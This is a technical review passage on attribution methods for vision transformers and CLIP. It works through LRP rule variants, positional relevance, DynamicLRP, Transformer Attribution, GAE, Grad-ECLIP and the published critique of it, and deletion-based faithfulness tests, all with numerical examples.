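The formula above favors positive weights, which correspond to positive contributions only if every input xᵢ is zero or greater. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) points out this restriction. The condition holds after a rectifier but not in a vision transformer, where normalized tokens and value vectors contain both positive and negative values and GELU outputs can be slightly negative.

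*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) gives a version that looks at the sign of each contribution cᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ:

share of input i = (cᵢⱼ + γcᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (cₖⱼ + γcₖⱼ⁺).

This can still fail if the neuron's value is negative, because extra weight on the positive contributions then moves the denominator towards zero. The generalized rule in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* avoids this by strengthening the positive contributions when the neuron's value is positive and the negative ones when it is negative. With the bias counted among the contributions, the denominator keeps the neuron's sign and can't get closer to zero.

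Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and −2 with weights 1 and 2. The contributions are 3 and −4, so the neuron's value is −1. The table shows a relevance of 1 divided between the two inputs, with γ = 0.25 in the last three rows.

| Rule | Weighted contributions | Share of input 3 | Share of input −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 3 and −4 | −3 | 4 |
| γ on positive weights | 3.75 and −5 | −3 | 4 |
| γ on positive contributions | 3.75 and −4 | −15 | 16 |
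| Generalized γ-rule | 3 and −5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Both weights are positive, so the simple formula scales everything equally and has no effect. The contribution-based version makes the shares much larger, and only the generalized rule reduces them. All four conserve relevance exactly, so checking the sum wouldn't distinguish them.

A pure z⁺-rule passes relevance only through positive contributions, so it also has nowhere to send a neuron's relevance when all of that neuron's contributions are negative. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z⁺-rule lost part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with hidden values of both signs. Their own rule divides each neuron's relevance between its positive and negative contributions, with a larger share going to the positive ones when the neuron is more active relative to the rest of its layer. This rule conserved the output and was the most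 faithful of the rules they tested on that network.

### Choosing γ

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives 0.25 as the common value and describes a typical setup for convolutional networks. The setup uses a special rule for pixel values in the first layer, the γ-rule in the remaining convolutional layers, and the ε-rule in the fully connected layers.

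Published γ settings for vision transformers differ widely. Nishankar and colleagues use 0.25 in the linear layers of all their models, but only 0.05 in the convolutions of EfficientViT, which combines attention with deep stacks of convolutions. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, use 0.001 in the linear layers of a standard ViT-B/16 and 130 in its only convolution, the patch embedding. They tuned this setting to resemble AttnLRP. With these values, the linear layers follow the ε-rule almost exactly, while the patch embedding passes on nearly all relevance through positive weights.

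Too small a γ leaves the noise in place, while too large a γ removes evidence against the score inside the network. For example, if a patch of cat fur suppresses a neuron that responds to dogs, the patch receives negative relevance through this neuron under the ε-rule, but almost none under a very large γ. The map can still contain negative values. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* explains that, when the rule suppresses negative contributions, the signs at the input largely follow those at the final layer. In CLIP, relevance can already be negative at an entry of the image embedding, depending on the text, and a large γ carries that sign back to the patches.

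Nishankar and colleagues note that conservation holds for every value of γ, so it can't be used to choose one. They describe the choice as a trade-off in which a cleaner map comes with a bias towards positive evidence. Achtibat and colleagues list the need to adjust γ for vision transformers as a limitation of their method.

### Patch content and position

Once relevance has passed back through the first layer normalization, one more addition remains, that of the patch embedding E and the constant position embedding P. The addition rule splits the relevance between content and position:

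R(P) = P / (P + E) · R,

again feature by feature. Suppose a token has two features, with content values 3 and −1, position values 1 and 2, and relevances 2 and 1. The content receives 1.5 and −1, a total of 0.5, and the position receives 0.5 and 2, a total of 2.5.

This patch would get a relevance of 3 in a map of whole tokens, but only 0.5 in a map of patch content or pixels, because the position embedding would absorb the rest as a bias would. Two maps from the same backward pass can therefore look different just because they stop on different sides of the step that adds the position embedding. Relevance that reaches the initial CLS token belongs to no patch in either map, since that token starts from a learned constant.

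Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods violate conservation by leaving out the positional part. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of content and position, assigns relevance to each and combines the results. The splitting rule conserves relevance, but the final map does not, because it adds up only the positive values. In the example, it would give the patch 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 4 instead of 3.

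PA-LRP was tested on DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet, by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Accuracy should stay high when the least relevant pixels are masked first and fall quickly when the most relevant are masked first. The results below rank pixels by their relevance for the predicted class.

| DeiT size | Least relevant first: AttnLRP | Least relevant first: PA-LRP | Most relevant first: AttnLRP | Most relevant first: PA-LRP |
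|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Small | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Base | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

PA-LRP did better at all three model sizes when the least relevant pixels were removed first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it did worse in three of six comparisons, including those on maps for the correct class, by at most 1.2 points. Its maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better. On the Base model, the average overlap with the labelled object and background regions rose from 50.1% to 51.4%.

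In example images, the positional relevance alone covered whole objects, while AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position captures structure and larger regions. However, the test masks patches but never removes the position embeddings to which this relevance belongs. Clipping negative values may also explain part of the gain. In a test on the language model Llama 2-7b, Bakish and colleagues removed the mechanism that collects positive positional relevance separately in each layer. The score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. That model encodes position inside attention, unlike CLIP's image encoder, and they report no such comparison for images.

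### DynamicLRP: rules for single operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to a model's modules, such as linear or attention layers, so a new architecture needs new code. The software can also miss a layer. Nishankar and colleagues warn that if a normalization layer lacks its rule, a token's total relevance becomes zero and no error message appears. They added a check that stops the program if this happens.

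Lee and Millan Arias instead attach rules to the basic operations that make up modules, such as matrix multiplication and addition. PyTorch already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows that graph backward and applies one of 47 rules at each step.

To divide relevance between the summands of a + b, DynamicLRP needs the values of a and b, but PyTorch does not store them because the derivative with respect to either is 1. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a Promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the summands. It then calculates the postponed relevances and passes them along the path it has already searched. Skip connections can block this process, because the search along one path may need an operation that is still waiting for relevance from the other. In that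 case, DynamicLRP lets the search run ahead of the usual order. In ViT-B/16, 224 of the 779 operations create a Promise.

Gradient times input needs none of this, but DynamicLRP does because it divides relevance in proportion to absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues do. This avoids the split into 20 and −19, but it also gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the feature.

For ViT-B/16, Lee and Millan Arias did not propagate relevance through the softmax, following CP-LRP. They then replaced patches with blurred versions, four at a time, and measured the area between the curves for replacing the least relevant patches first and the most relevant patches first.

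| Method | Area between curves | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not measured | over 12 GB |
| Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| Random order | −0.023 | | |

The equal scores suggest that the absolute-value split did little harm in this test, although the two programs may differ in other ways. The paper identifies the images as ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, in its description of the experiment, but as CIFAR-10 in the caption to the results. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library.

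DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. One of these models is SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP. The rules covered all of its operations, but Lee and Millan Arias did not test the faithfulness of its maps.

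## Attention maps weighted by relevance or gradients

The LRP rules described so far carry relevance through every layer to the patches. Other methods build a heatmap from the attention weights, which already link each token to every other token. These weights are the same for every text, so the methods multiply each weight, or a relevance assigned to it, by a gradient of the score. Of these methods, Transformer Attribution keeps the most of LRP. Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE) drops LRP and keeps the gradients, and Grad-ECLIP applies a similar calculation to the last block of CLIP's image encoder.

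### Transformer Attribution

Chefer and colleagues designed Transformer Attribution after finding that the LRP variants they tried on a vision transformer gave nearly the same map for every class. On CLIP, the same fault would make the maps for "dog" and "cat" look alike. Transformer Attribution still runs an LRP pass, but only to assign a relevance to each attention weight. The gradient then makes the map specific to a class.

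The pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the target class, so relevances are fractions of the score. In linear layers, relevance flows only through positive contributions, as under the z⁺-rule. The general rule behind the method is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ xⱼ · (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ) · Rᵢ / yᵢ,

for a layer with inputs xⱼ and outputs yᵢ. Chefer and colleagues state that this rule conserves relevance. It does so for a linear layer without biases, where it is the ε-rule with ε = 0. For the softmax, however, it is the same formula that AttnLRP uses, which does not conserve relevance.

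Two operations need extra care because they combine two inputs that both depend on the image. As described earlier, the rule doubles the total at a matrix product, such as attention weights times values, and it can produce very large shares at a skip connection. Chefer and colleagues fix both problems by rescaling. If the two inputs u and v first receive relevances that total Sᵤ and Sᵥ, and a total of S arrived, then the relevances of u become

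R̄ᵘ = [ |Sᵤ| / (|Sᵤ| + |Sᵥ|) ] · (S / Sᵤ) · Rᵘ,

and those of v change in the same way. The two new totals always add up to S.

At a matrix product, Sᵤ and Sᵥ both equal S, so the formula halves every relevance. Achtibat and colleagues later justified this equal split with Shapley values. At a skip connection, the formula changes nothing if both totals have the same sign as S. If the signs differ, it rescales the relevances and reverses the sign of some. For example, if a relevance of 1 arrives, the skip connection's shares might total 20 and the branch's shares −19, with −25 at one token and 6 at another. After rescaling, the totals are 0.51 and 0.49, which still sum to 1. But the −25 has become 0.64 and the 6 has become −0.15, so the strongest evidence against the score now counts as evidence for it.

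Once every attention matrix A has a matching matrix R of relevances, the method computes one matrix per block and multiplies them together:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺,

C = Ā₁₂ · Ā₁₁ · … · Ā₁.

Here ∇A contains the derivative of the score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the superscript + replaces negative entries with zero. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection. The subscripts number the twelve blocks, starting from the input. The heatmap is the CLS token's row of C, without the entry for the CLS token itself, arranged on the 14 × 14 grid of patches and enlarged to the size of the image.

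The method no longer conserves relevance once it multiplies R by the gradient. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the result approximates a mean squared relevance instead of a relevance. If each weight's relevance were its value times its gradient, R = A · ∇A, then the gradient would be R/A and the product would be R²/A. Because R² is never negative, evidence against the score would be counted as evidence for it.

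The earlier attention head, with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and −2, shows this. Its output of 2.5 is also the score, so the score's gradients with respect to the two weights are 4 and −2. Transformer Attribution starts from a relevance of 1, assigns the two weights relevances of 0.6 and −0.1 after halving, and multiplies these by the gradients. The table leaves out the identity matrix and includes GAE, which uses the attention weights in place of R.

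| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| GAE | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Transformer Attribution | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Transformer Attribution gives patch 2 a positive value even though the patch lowers the output by 0.5. Its relevance and gradient are both negative, so their product is positive, and the method keeps it when it sets negative entries to zero. This doesn't happen to every weight in a full model, because the linear layers pass relevance only through positive contributions. A weight's relevance and gradient can therefore have opposite signs, and the method then sets the entry to zero.

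In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) modify the method for text models. They keep relevance only in heads that usually attend to a fixed relative position or to a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject. They then scale up the remaining relevance to restore the original total. For example, if the selected heads held 3 of 5 units of relevance, they would hold all 5 after rescaling, including the 2 that LRP had assigned to other heads. The grammatical criterion also has no equivalent for image patches.

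### GAE: attention weights in place of relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed LRP from the method. GAE replaces the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

R ← R + Ā · R.

R starts as the identity matrix, and the second line runs once per block, from the first block to the last. This gives the same product of matrices as in Transformer Attribution. GAE has further rules for models in which text tokens attend to image tokens. These two lines are enough for CLIP because its encoders exchange no information before the cosine similarity is computed.

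The change makes the method much easier to implement. As Chefer and colleagues note, GAE needs only a few hooks that read the attention matrices and their gradients, while LRP needs special code for every layer. On ImageNet, the two methods' scores in deletion tests were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and the GAE paper concludes that LRP is unnecessary even in models that use only self-attention. But the comparison shows only that relevance adds little when a method uses it just to weight attention matrices that the gradient also weights. Neither method's map conserves relevance down to the patches.

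Before it takes the positive part, GAE is closer to conservation than Transformer Attribution is. In the example, ∇A ⊙ A gives 3 and −0.5, the same as CP-LRP, and the sum is conserved until GAE removes the −0.5. Cui and Fan take the positive part of the gradient alone, which gives the same result because attention weights are never negative. Achtibat and colleagues object that GAE cannot show evidence against the score because it removes negative values.

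GAE removes negative entries in each head before averaging across heads, which also distorts the positive entries. Suppose a patch contributes 2 through one head and −2 through another. Its net contribution is zero, but GAE replaces the −2 with zero and gets an average of 1, the same as for a patch that contributes 1 through both heads.

### Multiplying the matrices across blocks

Multiplying the maps across blocks causes further errors, which would remain even if GAE kept negative values. Suppose only patch B holds content that matters for the score. In an early block, patch C attends to B and copies this content, and in a later block the CLS token attends to C. With one head per block and no other effects, the score is the product of the two attention weights and B's value, say a cosine of 0.25.

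CP-LRP sends the relevance of 0.25 back to C and then to B, where all of it stays. In GAE, the later block's entry for the CLS token and C is 0.25, the attention weight times its gradient. The early block's entry for C and B is also 0.25, because its gradient already includes the effect of later blocks. Multiplying the two entries therefore counts the later step twice and gives B a value of 0.0625. Patch C gets 0.25, because using the identity matrix amounts to assuming that C kept its own content.

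| Patch | CP-LRP | GAE, cosine | GAE, cosine times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 625 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| B's share of the map | 100% | 20% | 96% |

The last column shows the result of explaining the cosine times 100. Every gradient grows 100-fold, but the identity matrix does not change, so a path through one attention step grows 100-fold and a path through two steps grows 10,000-fold. The relative values in GAE's map therefore depend on the scale of the score, whereas the same change would only multiply an LRP map by 100. Transformer Attribution has the same problem, because it also adds an identity matrix to a term that grows with the gradient.

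In a real model, the score depends on many paths, which makes the entries smaller, and averaging over twelve heads reduces them further. When all entries are small, products of several entries contribute little, so the map is close to the sum of the individual blocks' maps. Long paths dominate when the entries are large. Two papers that apply GAE to CLIP can therefore produce different maps from the same formula if one explains the cosine and the other the scaled cosine.

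An experiment on Transformer Attribution suggests that the last block alone accounts for much of the method's performance. Chefer and colleagues compared their full method with a version that used only the attention matrix closest to the output. When they thresholded the maps to outline objects in ImageNet pictures, the full method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 78.3% for the last block alone and 60.3% for a block near the input. These figures measure agreement with object outlines, not faithfulness, but the last block also did nearly as well as the full method in their deletion tests.

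### When a last-layer map equals CP-LRP

In the last block, only the CLS token's row of the attention matrix affects the score, since CLIP ignores the final states of the patches. Let Aᵢ be the CLS token's attention to token i in one head, Vᵢ the value vector of that token, and O = Σᵢ AᵢVᵢ the head's output. The identity that Cui and Fan prove, mentioned earlier, is then

∂f/∂Aᵢ = Vᵢ · ∂f/∂O.

Multiplying both sides by Aᵢ and adding over all tokens gives

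Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∂f/∂Aᵢ = (Σᵢ AᵢVᵢ) · ∂f/∂O = O · ∂f/∂O.

The left side adds up attention weight times gradient, and the right side is the head's output times its gradient. If the head's output has relevance Rₚ = Oₚ · ∂f/∂Oₚ in each entry p, CP-LRP gives token i

R(Vᵢ) = Σₚ (AᵢVᵢₚ / Oₚ) · Rₚ = Σₚ AᵢVᵢₚ · ∂f/∂Oₚ = Aᵢ · ∂f/∂Aᵢ.

Token by token, attention times gradient is therefore the relevance that CP-LRP assigns to the values.

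The condition on Rₚ requires every step between the attention output and the score to be linear during the backward pass. The user has to treat several quantities as constants, namely the length of the image embedding, the divisors in two layer normalizations (the final one and the one before the feed-forward layer), and the factor Φ(z) in GELU. The linear layers must use the ε-rule with ε = 0 instead of the γ-rule. Published versions of GAE take the ordinary gradient, so they hold none of these quantities constant.

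An example shows how much depends on the embedding's length alone. As before, let the image embedding be (3, 4) and the text embedding (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.6. The example leaves out the feed-forward layer and the layer normalizations. Suppose attention adds (2, 0) to the image embedding from patch 1 and (0, 3) from patch 2, and the skip connection adds (1, 1).

| Source | Contribution | Length held constant | Ordinary gradient | Positive part |
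|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Patch 2 | (0, 3) | 0 | −0.288 | 0 |
| Skip connection | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.032 | |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0 | |

With the length held constant, the patches receive 0.4 of the 0.6. With the ordinary gradient, their values add up to −0.032, even though the cosine is positive. Patch 2's negative value reflects a real effect, since removing the patch would raise the cosine to 0.95. GAE discards this value and keeps the 0.256 for patch 1, so its map doesn't conserve the score or show that patch 2 lowers it.

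A GAE user can obtain the CP-LRP map at this layer with a few lines of code that detach the later denominators and the GELU factor, keep the negative values, and sum the heads instead of averaging them. Averaging only divides the map by twelve. Keeping the negative values also makes the map linear in the text vector again.

Such a map is CP-LRP stopped one layer down. It sums to the relevance of the attention output, not to the whole score. The rest of the score is on the skip connection (0.2 in the example) and on biases. Some relevance also goes to the CLS token's attention to itself. The backward pass has to continue through the earlier blocks to assign the skip connection's part to patches and to undo the mixing between patch tokens. Multiplying GAE's matrices together isn't a substitute, as the example with patches B and C showed.

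### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP starts from almost the same quantity. Its derivation approximates the score by a weighted sum of the entries of the CLS token's attention output, and takes the derivative of the score with respect to each entry as the weight. Writing out the attention output then divides this sum among the tokens. *Grad-ECLIP* defines the value of token i on the heatmap as

Hᵢ = ( Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · V_ic )⁺, w_c = ∂s/∂O_c,

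where c runs over the entries of the vectors and λᵢ is a weight for the token's position. If λᵢ were the attention weight Aᵢ, this would be the positive part of Aᵢ · ∂s/∂Aᵢ, or GAE in the last block with one head.

The published method uses a different λᵢ. The paper reports that the softmax weights in CLIP were so concentrated on a few patches that the resulting heatmap looked like the raw attention map. The method therefore skips the softmax and rescales the query-key similarities linearly, with the lowest set to 0 and the highest to 1. For three patches with scaled similarities of 10, 8 and 0, softmax and linear rescaling give the following weights.

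| Similarity | Softmax weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.00004 | 0 |

The second patch's weight rises from about 14% of the first patch's to 80%. This makes the heatmap fuller, but the model combined the values with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The terms λᵢVᵢ no longer add up to the head's output, so the map no longer shows how any quantity that CLIP computed divides among the patches. The patch with the lowest similarity always gets a weight of zero, even if its value vector affects the score.

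To draw a heatmap, Grad-ECLIP also replaces the last block's twelve heads with a single head that spans all 768 entries. For example, with two heads and two patches, the scaled similarities might be 3 and 0 in the first head and 0 and 3 in the second. The first head then puts 95% of its attention on patch 1, and the second puts 95% on patch 2. A merged head adds the similarities, which gives both patches the same total, so each gets 50% of the attention. Every entry of the output then mixes the two patches equally, whereas each original head's entries came mostly from one patch.

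For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last block, because adding earlier blocks made the maps less faithful in the paper's tests. For text, it sums maps from the last eight blocks of the text encoder. In the paper's deletion and insertion tests on CLIP, the image maps did better than GAE's. This result is consistent with the steps above, since a map can rank patches well without dividing the score correctly.

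### Cui and Fan's critique

Cui and Fan claim that Grad-ECLIP is a variant of the attention-based methods it was meant to replace. They also claim that its maps explain a different model from CLIP.

Cui and Fan's first claim follows from the identity above. The sum Σ_c w_c V_ic in Grad-ECLIP's formula equals the gradient of the score with respect to token i's attention weight, so a method can skip the value vectors and multiply the attention gradient by λᵢ directly. Cui and Fan call this version Attention-ECLIP. They compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet images, deleting 10% of the pixels at each step, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.006, which they attribute to numerical and implementation details. The chain rule already proves that the two methods are equivalent, which makes Grad-ECLIP less novel than its authors suggest but does not make its maps wrong.

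The second claim is more serious because switching to one head changes the forward pass. Cui and Fan computed all four image-text scores for two images and their matching texts, using both the original CLIP and the single-head version.

| Image and text | Original CLIP | Single-head version |
|---|---|---|
| Image a, text a (match) | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Image b, text b (match) | 35.06 | 17.50 |
| Image b, text a (mismatch) | 16.26 | 22.53 |
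| Image a, text b (mismatch) | 14.11 | 15.71 |

The original model scores matches at least 12 points above mismatches. In the altered model, a mismatch gets the highest score, and image b scores higher with image a's text than with its own. Two images alone are weak evidence, but the appendix also reports a test on 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet's categories.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
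|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.90% | 83.39% |
| Single head in the last block of the image encoder | 2.22% | 5.23% |
| Single head in the last block of the text encoder | 51.93% | 80.50% |
| Single head in the last eight blocks of the text encoder | 31.29% | 57.38% |

Changing one block of the image encoder nearly destroys CLIP's ability to classify images. The gradients and similarities in a Grad-ECLIP heatmap come from this altered model. *Grad-ECLIP* discloses the change and compares heatmaps made with one head and with twelve, but that comparison does not include the two models' scores.

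Cui and Fan conclude from this that an explanation must be faithful to the original model. They accept that some established methods explain a simpler substitute model, but note that those methods train the substitute to imitate the original. Grad-ECLIP instead reuses the original weights in a structure they were not trained for. The objection doesn't apply to CP-LRP, because holding attention weights and denominators constant changes only the backward pass.

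Their second principle, that an explanation should align with the model's performance, is less convincing. They find it unreasonable that the heatmap clearly marks the right object when the altered model gives a matching pair a low score, but a low score can still come mostly from the right object. The heatmap should show that the score is lower, and a conserved map would do so because its values would sum to 17.55 instead of 29.10. Grad-ECLIP's map cannot show this, because keeping only the positive part and rescaling the weights removes the link between the map's values and the score.

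To explain why the maps still look good, Cui and Fan distinguish the attention weights from their gradients. The attention weights record where the model attended, while the gradients show where more attention would raise the score. Because Grad-ECLIP flattens the attention weights, its map depends mainly on the gradient and shows what the model ought to look at. In one test, they froze everything in the altered model except its attention map, which they adjusted step by step to raise the score. The product of attention and gradient changed as the model improved, but Grad-ECLIP's rescaled weights stayed the same throughout. They show this only for example images, so the test illustrates their explanation more than it confirms it.

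Cui and Fan also object to the rescaled weights. They describe Grad-ECLIP as scaling each query and key to length 1 before comparing them, although the formula in the *Grad-ECLIP* paper does not include this step. Scaling can reverse the order of two patches. With a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the model attends more to the second patch. After scaling to length 1, the similarities are 0.8 and about 0.71, so the first patch gets the larger weight. Cui and Fan give the final weights as 8.60 and 0. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 must give 1 and 0, but this error does not affect the reversal.

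In their deletion and insertion tests, Grad-ECLIP did slightly better without these weights. Deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 49.1% without the weights, and from 70.9% to 51.6% with them. *Grad-ECLIP* reports the opposite in its own tests, which used much smaller steps and stopped once half the pixels had changed. Whether the weights help therefore seems to depend on the details of the test.

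These figures also limit what the critique proves. The altered model could not come close to the starting accuracy of 71%, so the tests must have run the changed images through the original CLIP. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the altered model's heatmaps still lowered the original model's accuracy by about 20 points. The table has no random ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show how good the maps are. Grad-ECLIP may still find patches that are important to CLIP, even though its numbers don't describe how CLIP used them.

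The critique is a preprint dated September 2026, and its authors have an interest in the outcome. They write that reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their own attention-based methods with Grad-ECLIP, and that Grad-ECLIP's recognition affected how their work was received. They had not yet released their code, but the algebra is easy to check by hand, and anyone with the public CLIP weights can repeat the accuracy test.

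The method can use all twelve heads instead of one and add up their maps, because the identity between value vectors and attention gradients holds in each head separately. *Grad-ECLIP* rejects this option because the resulting heatmaps also highlight the surroundings of the object named in the text. But a faithful map should include those surroundings if CLIP uses them, for example by treating a lawn as evidence for a dog.

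## Faithfulness tests on ImageNet vision transformers

A relevance map ranks the patches of an image. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked patches should lower the model's score quickly, while removing the bottom-ranked ones should hardly change it. Achtibat and colleagues, and several later groups, tested this on vision transformers that classify ImageNet photographs. These classifiers have almost the same architecture as CLIP's image encoder, but they score images against fixed classes instead of text, so the results are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

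### Deletion, insertion and the area between the curves

A deletion test replaces an image's patches one by one, starting with the most relevant, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with every patch replaced and restores the most relevant ones first, so a faithful map gives a large area.

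Suppose an image has four patches that contribute 5, 3, 2 and 0 to a score of 10, and a map ranks them in that order.

| Test | Score at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 10, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3.4 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 10, 10, 8, 5, 0 | 6.6 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 6.6 |

The last two rows have the same average because their tests go through the same images in opposite order. This holds whenever both tests use the same fill value, which is the colour or texture that replaces patches.

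Achtibat and colleagues measure the area between the two deletion curves, which is 6.6 − 3.4 = 3.2 here. A map that swaps the top two patches would score 2.4. A random ranking scores zero on average, because its reverse is also random.

All of these numbers depend only on how a map ranks the patches. A map with relevances of 500, 3, 2 and −40 would get the same results as one with 5, 3, 2 and 0, so the tests can't detect whether a map conserves the score.

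### Unnatural images and fill values

A photograph with grey squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the model has lost evidence. The fill value also affects the result. Black squares hide little of a black dog, so the test may make the dog appear unimportant. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use the area between the curves, which Brocki and Chung, and Blücher and colleagues, proposed as a more robust measure.

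In the example, subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average cancels any effect that is the same for every replaced patch. If each replaced patch lowered the score by an extra point, whatever it showed, deleting the most relevant patches first would give 10, 4, 0, −3 and −4. The average would drop from 3.4 to 1.4, so the map would look more faithful on the deletion test, although its ranking hadn't changed. The insertion average would also drop, from 6.6 to 4.6, so the map would look less faithful on the insertion test. The difference between the two averages would still be 3.2.

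This works because both curves lose the same amount after the same number of steps, but it doesn't work for damage that depends on which patches are missing. Removing the most relevant patches first may leave a hole in the middle of the photograph, while removing the least relevant first may strip its edges, and one kind of damage may affect a classifier more than the other. The black-dog problem also remains, because in both orders the black squares hide the background but not the dog.

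### Achtibat and colleagues' comparison

Achtibat and colleagues ran the test on a ViT-B/16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For every method except AtMan, they explained the class logit and left out the final softmax. They report the methods' scores with margins of ±0.02 to ±0.04.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 |
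| AtMan | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| GAE | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image. AtMan weakens the attention paid to one token at a time and records the effect on the output.

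KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by masking parts of the image in many combinations. Achtibat and colleagues divided each image into about 100 regions and used 2,000 samples per explanation. They masked regions with a value of 0.5 because 0 gave less faithful maps. Both LRP versions with the γ-rule did better on the test than KernelSHAP, even though KernelSHAP, like the test, measures the effects of removing parts of the image. The LRP versions also need only one backward pass.

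Gradient averaging may explain why Grad-CAM scores low here even though, as shown earlier, attention times gradient in the last block can equal CP-LRP's relevance at that layer. Achtibat and colleagues' Grad-CAM also weights the last attention map by its gradient, but Grad-CAM normally averages the gradient over all positions first. If this version does so too, it loses the information about which patch had a useful value vector, and the equality fails.

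Achtibat and colleagues left Transformer Attribution out of the table because they saw numerical instabilities in preliminary experiments. A stable version would probably score close to GAE here, since it nearly matched GAE in Chefer and colleagues' own deletion tests, although those tests measured something slightly different.

### Which rules bring the gain

The table contains a chain of four methods that starts at gradient times input and ends at AttnLRP.

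| Change | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input to CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 0.80 | 2.53 | 1.73 |
| ε-rule to γ-rule | 2.53 | 6.06 | 3.53 |
| CP-LRP to AttnLRP, both with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.19 | 0.13 |

The first change restores conservation by holding the attention weights and normalization denominators constant. It triples the score, but only brings the method level with GAE, which doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues got similar results for Llama 2-7b, where GAE scored just below CP-LRP on movie reviews (1.61) and well above it on Wikipedia (9.79). A conservative backward pass therefore had no consistent advantage over weighting attention by gradients.

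About two thirds of the total gain comes from the γ-rule, which leaves the amount of relevance almost unchanged but reduces the noise in how it is divided. The comparison doesn't include the γ-rule without the constant attention weights and denominators, so it can't show how much the rule would help without them. It also has no image result for AttnLRP with the ε-rule.

Propagating relevance through the softmax adds 0.13, which is more than the stated margins but much smaller than the other two gains. Achtibat and colleagues also found a minimal difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on the larger models ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 when both methods used the γ-rule. For a standard vision transformer, the choice between the two attention rules therefore matters much less for this test than the choice of rule in the linear layers.

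Achtibat and colleagues apply the γ-rule only outside the attention module, in the patch embedding and the feed-forward layers. They tune γ to the model and dataset, so the two best methods have an adjustable setting that gradient times input and the ε-rule lack. They also searched for good settings for AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data, so the comparison is not one-sided. One of the rollout settings discards unusually large attention values.

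### Later tests with the same measure

The DynamicLRP test described earlier partly replicates the results of Achtibat and colleagues. Lee and Millan Arias also found that AttnLRP scored well above integrated gradients, with gradient times input lower still. DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP without sending relevance through the softmax, which is further evidence that this step adds little. The two studies' absolute scores aren't comparable because they used different images and fill values.

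DynamicLRP uses a large γ only in the patch embedding, where the γ-rule mainly moves relevance between pixels of the same patch. The rule can change a patch's total relevance only by changing how much the bias absorbs. If the blurred patches coincide with the model's own patches, the large γ can hardly have improved their ranking.

The improvement over gradient times input must then have another source, which may be DynamicLRP's absolute-value rule at skip connections. This rule avoids large positive and negative shares that cancel. Achtibat and colleagues' gain may therefore come from damping such cancellations in general, and the γ-rule may be just one way to do this.

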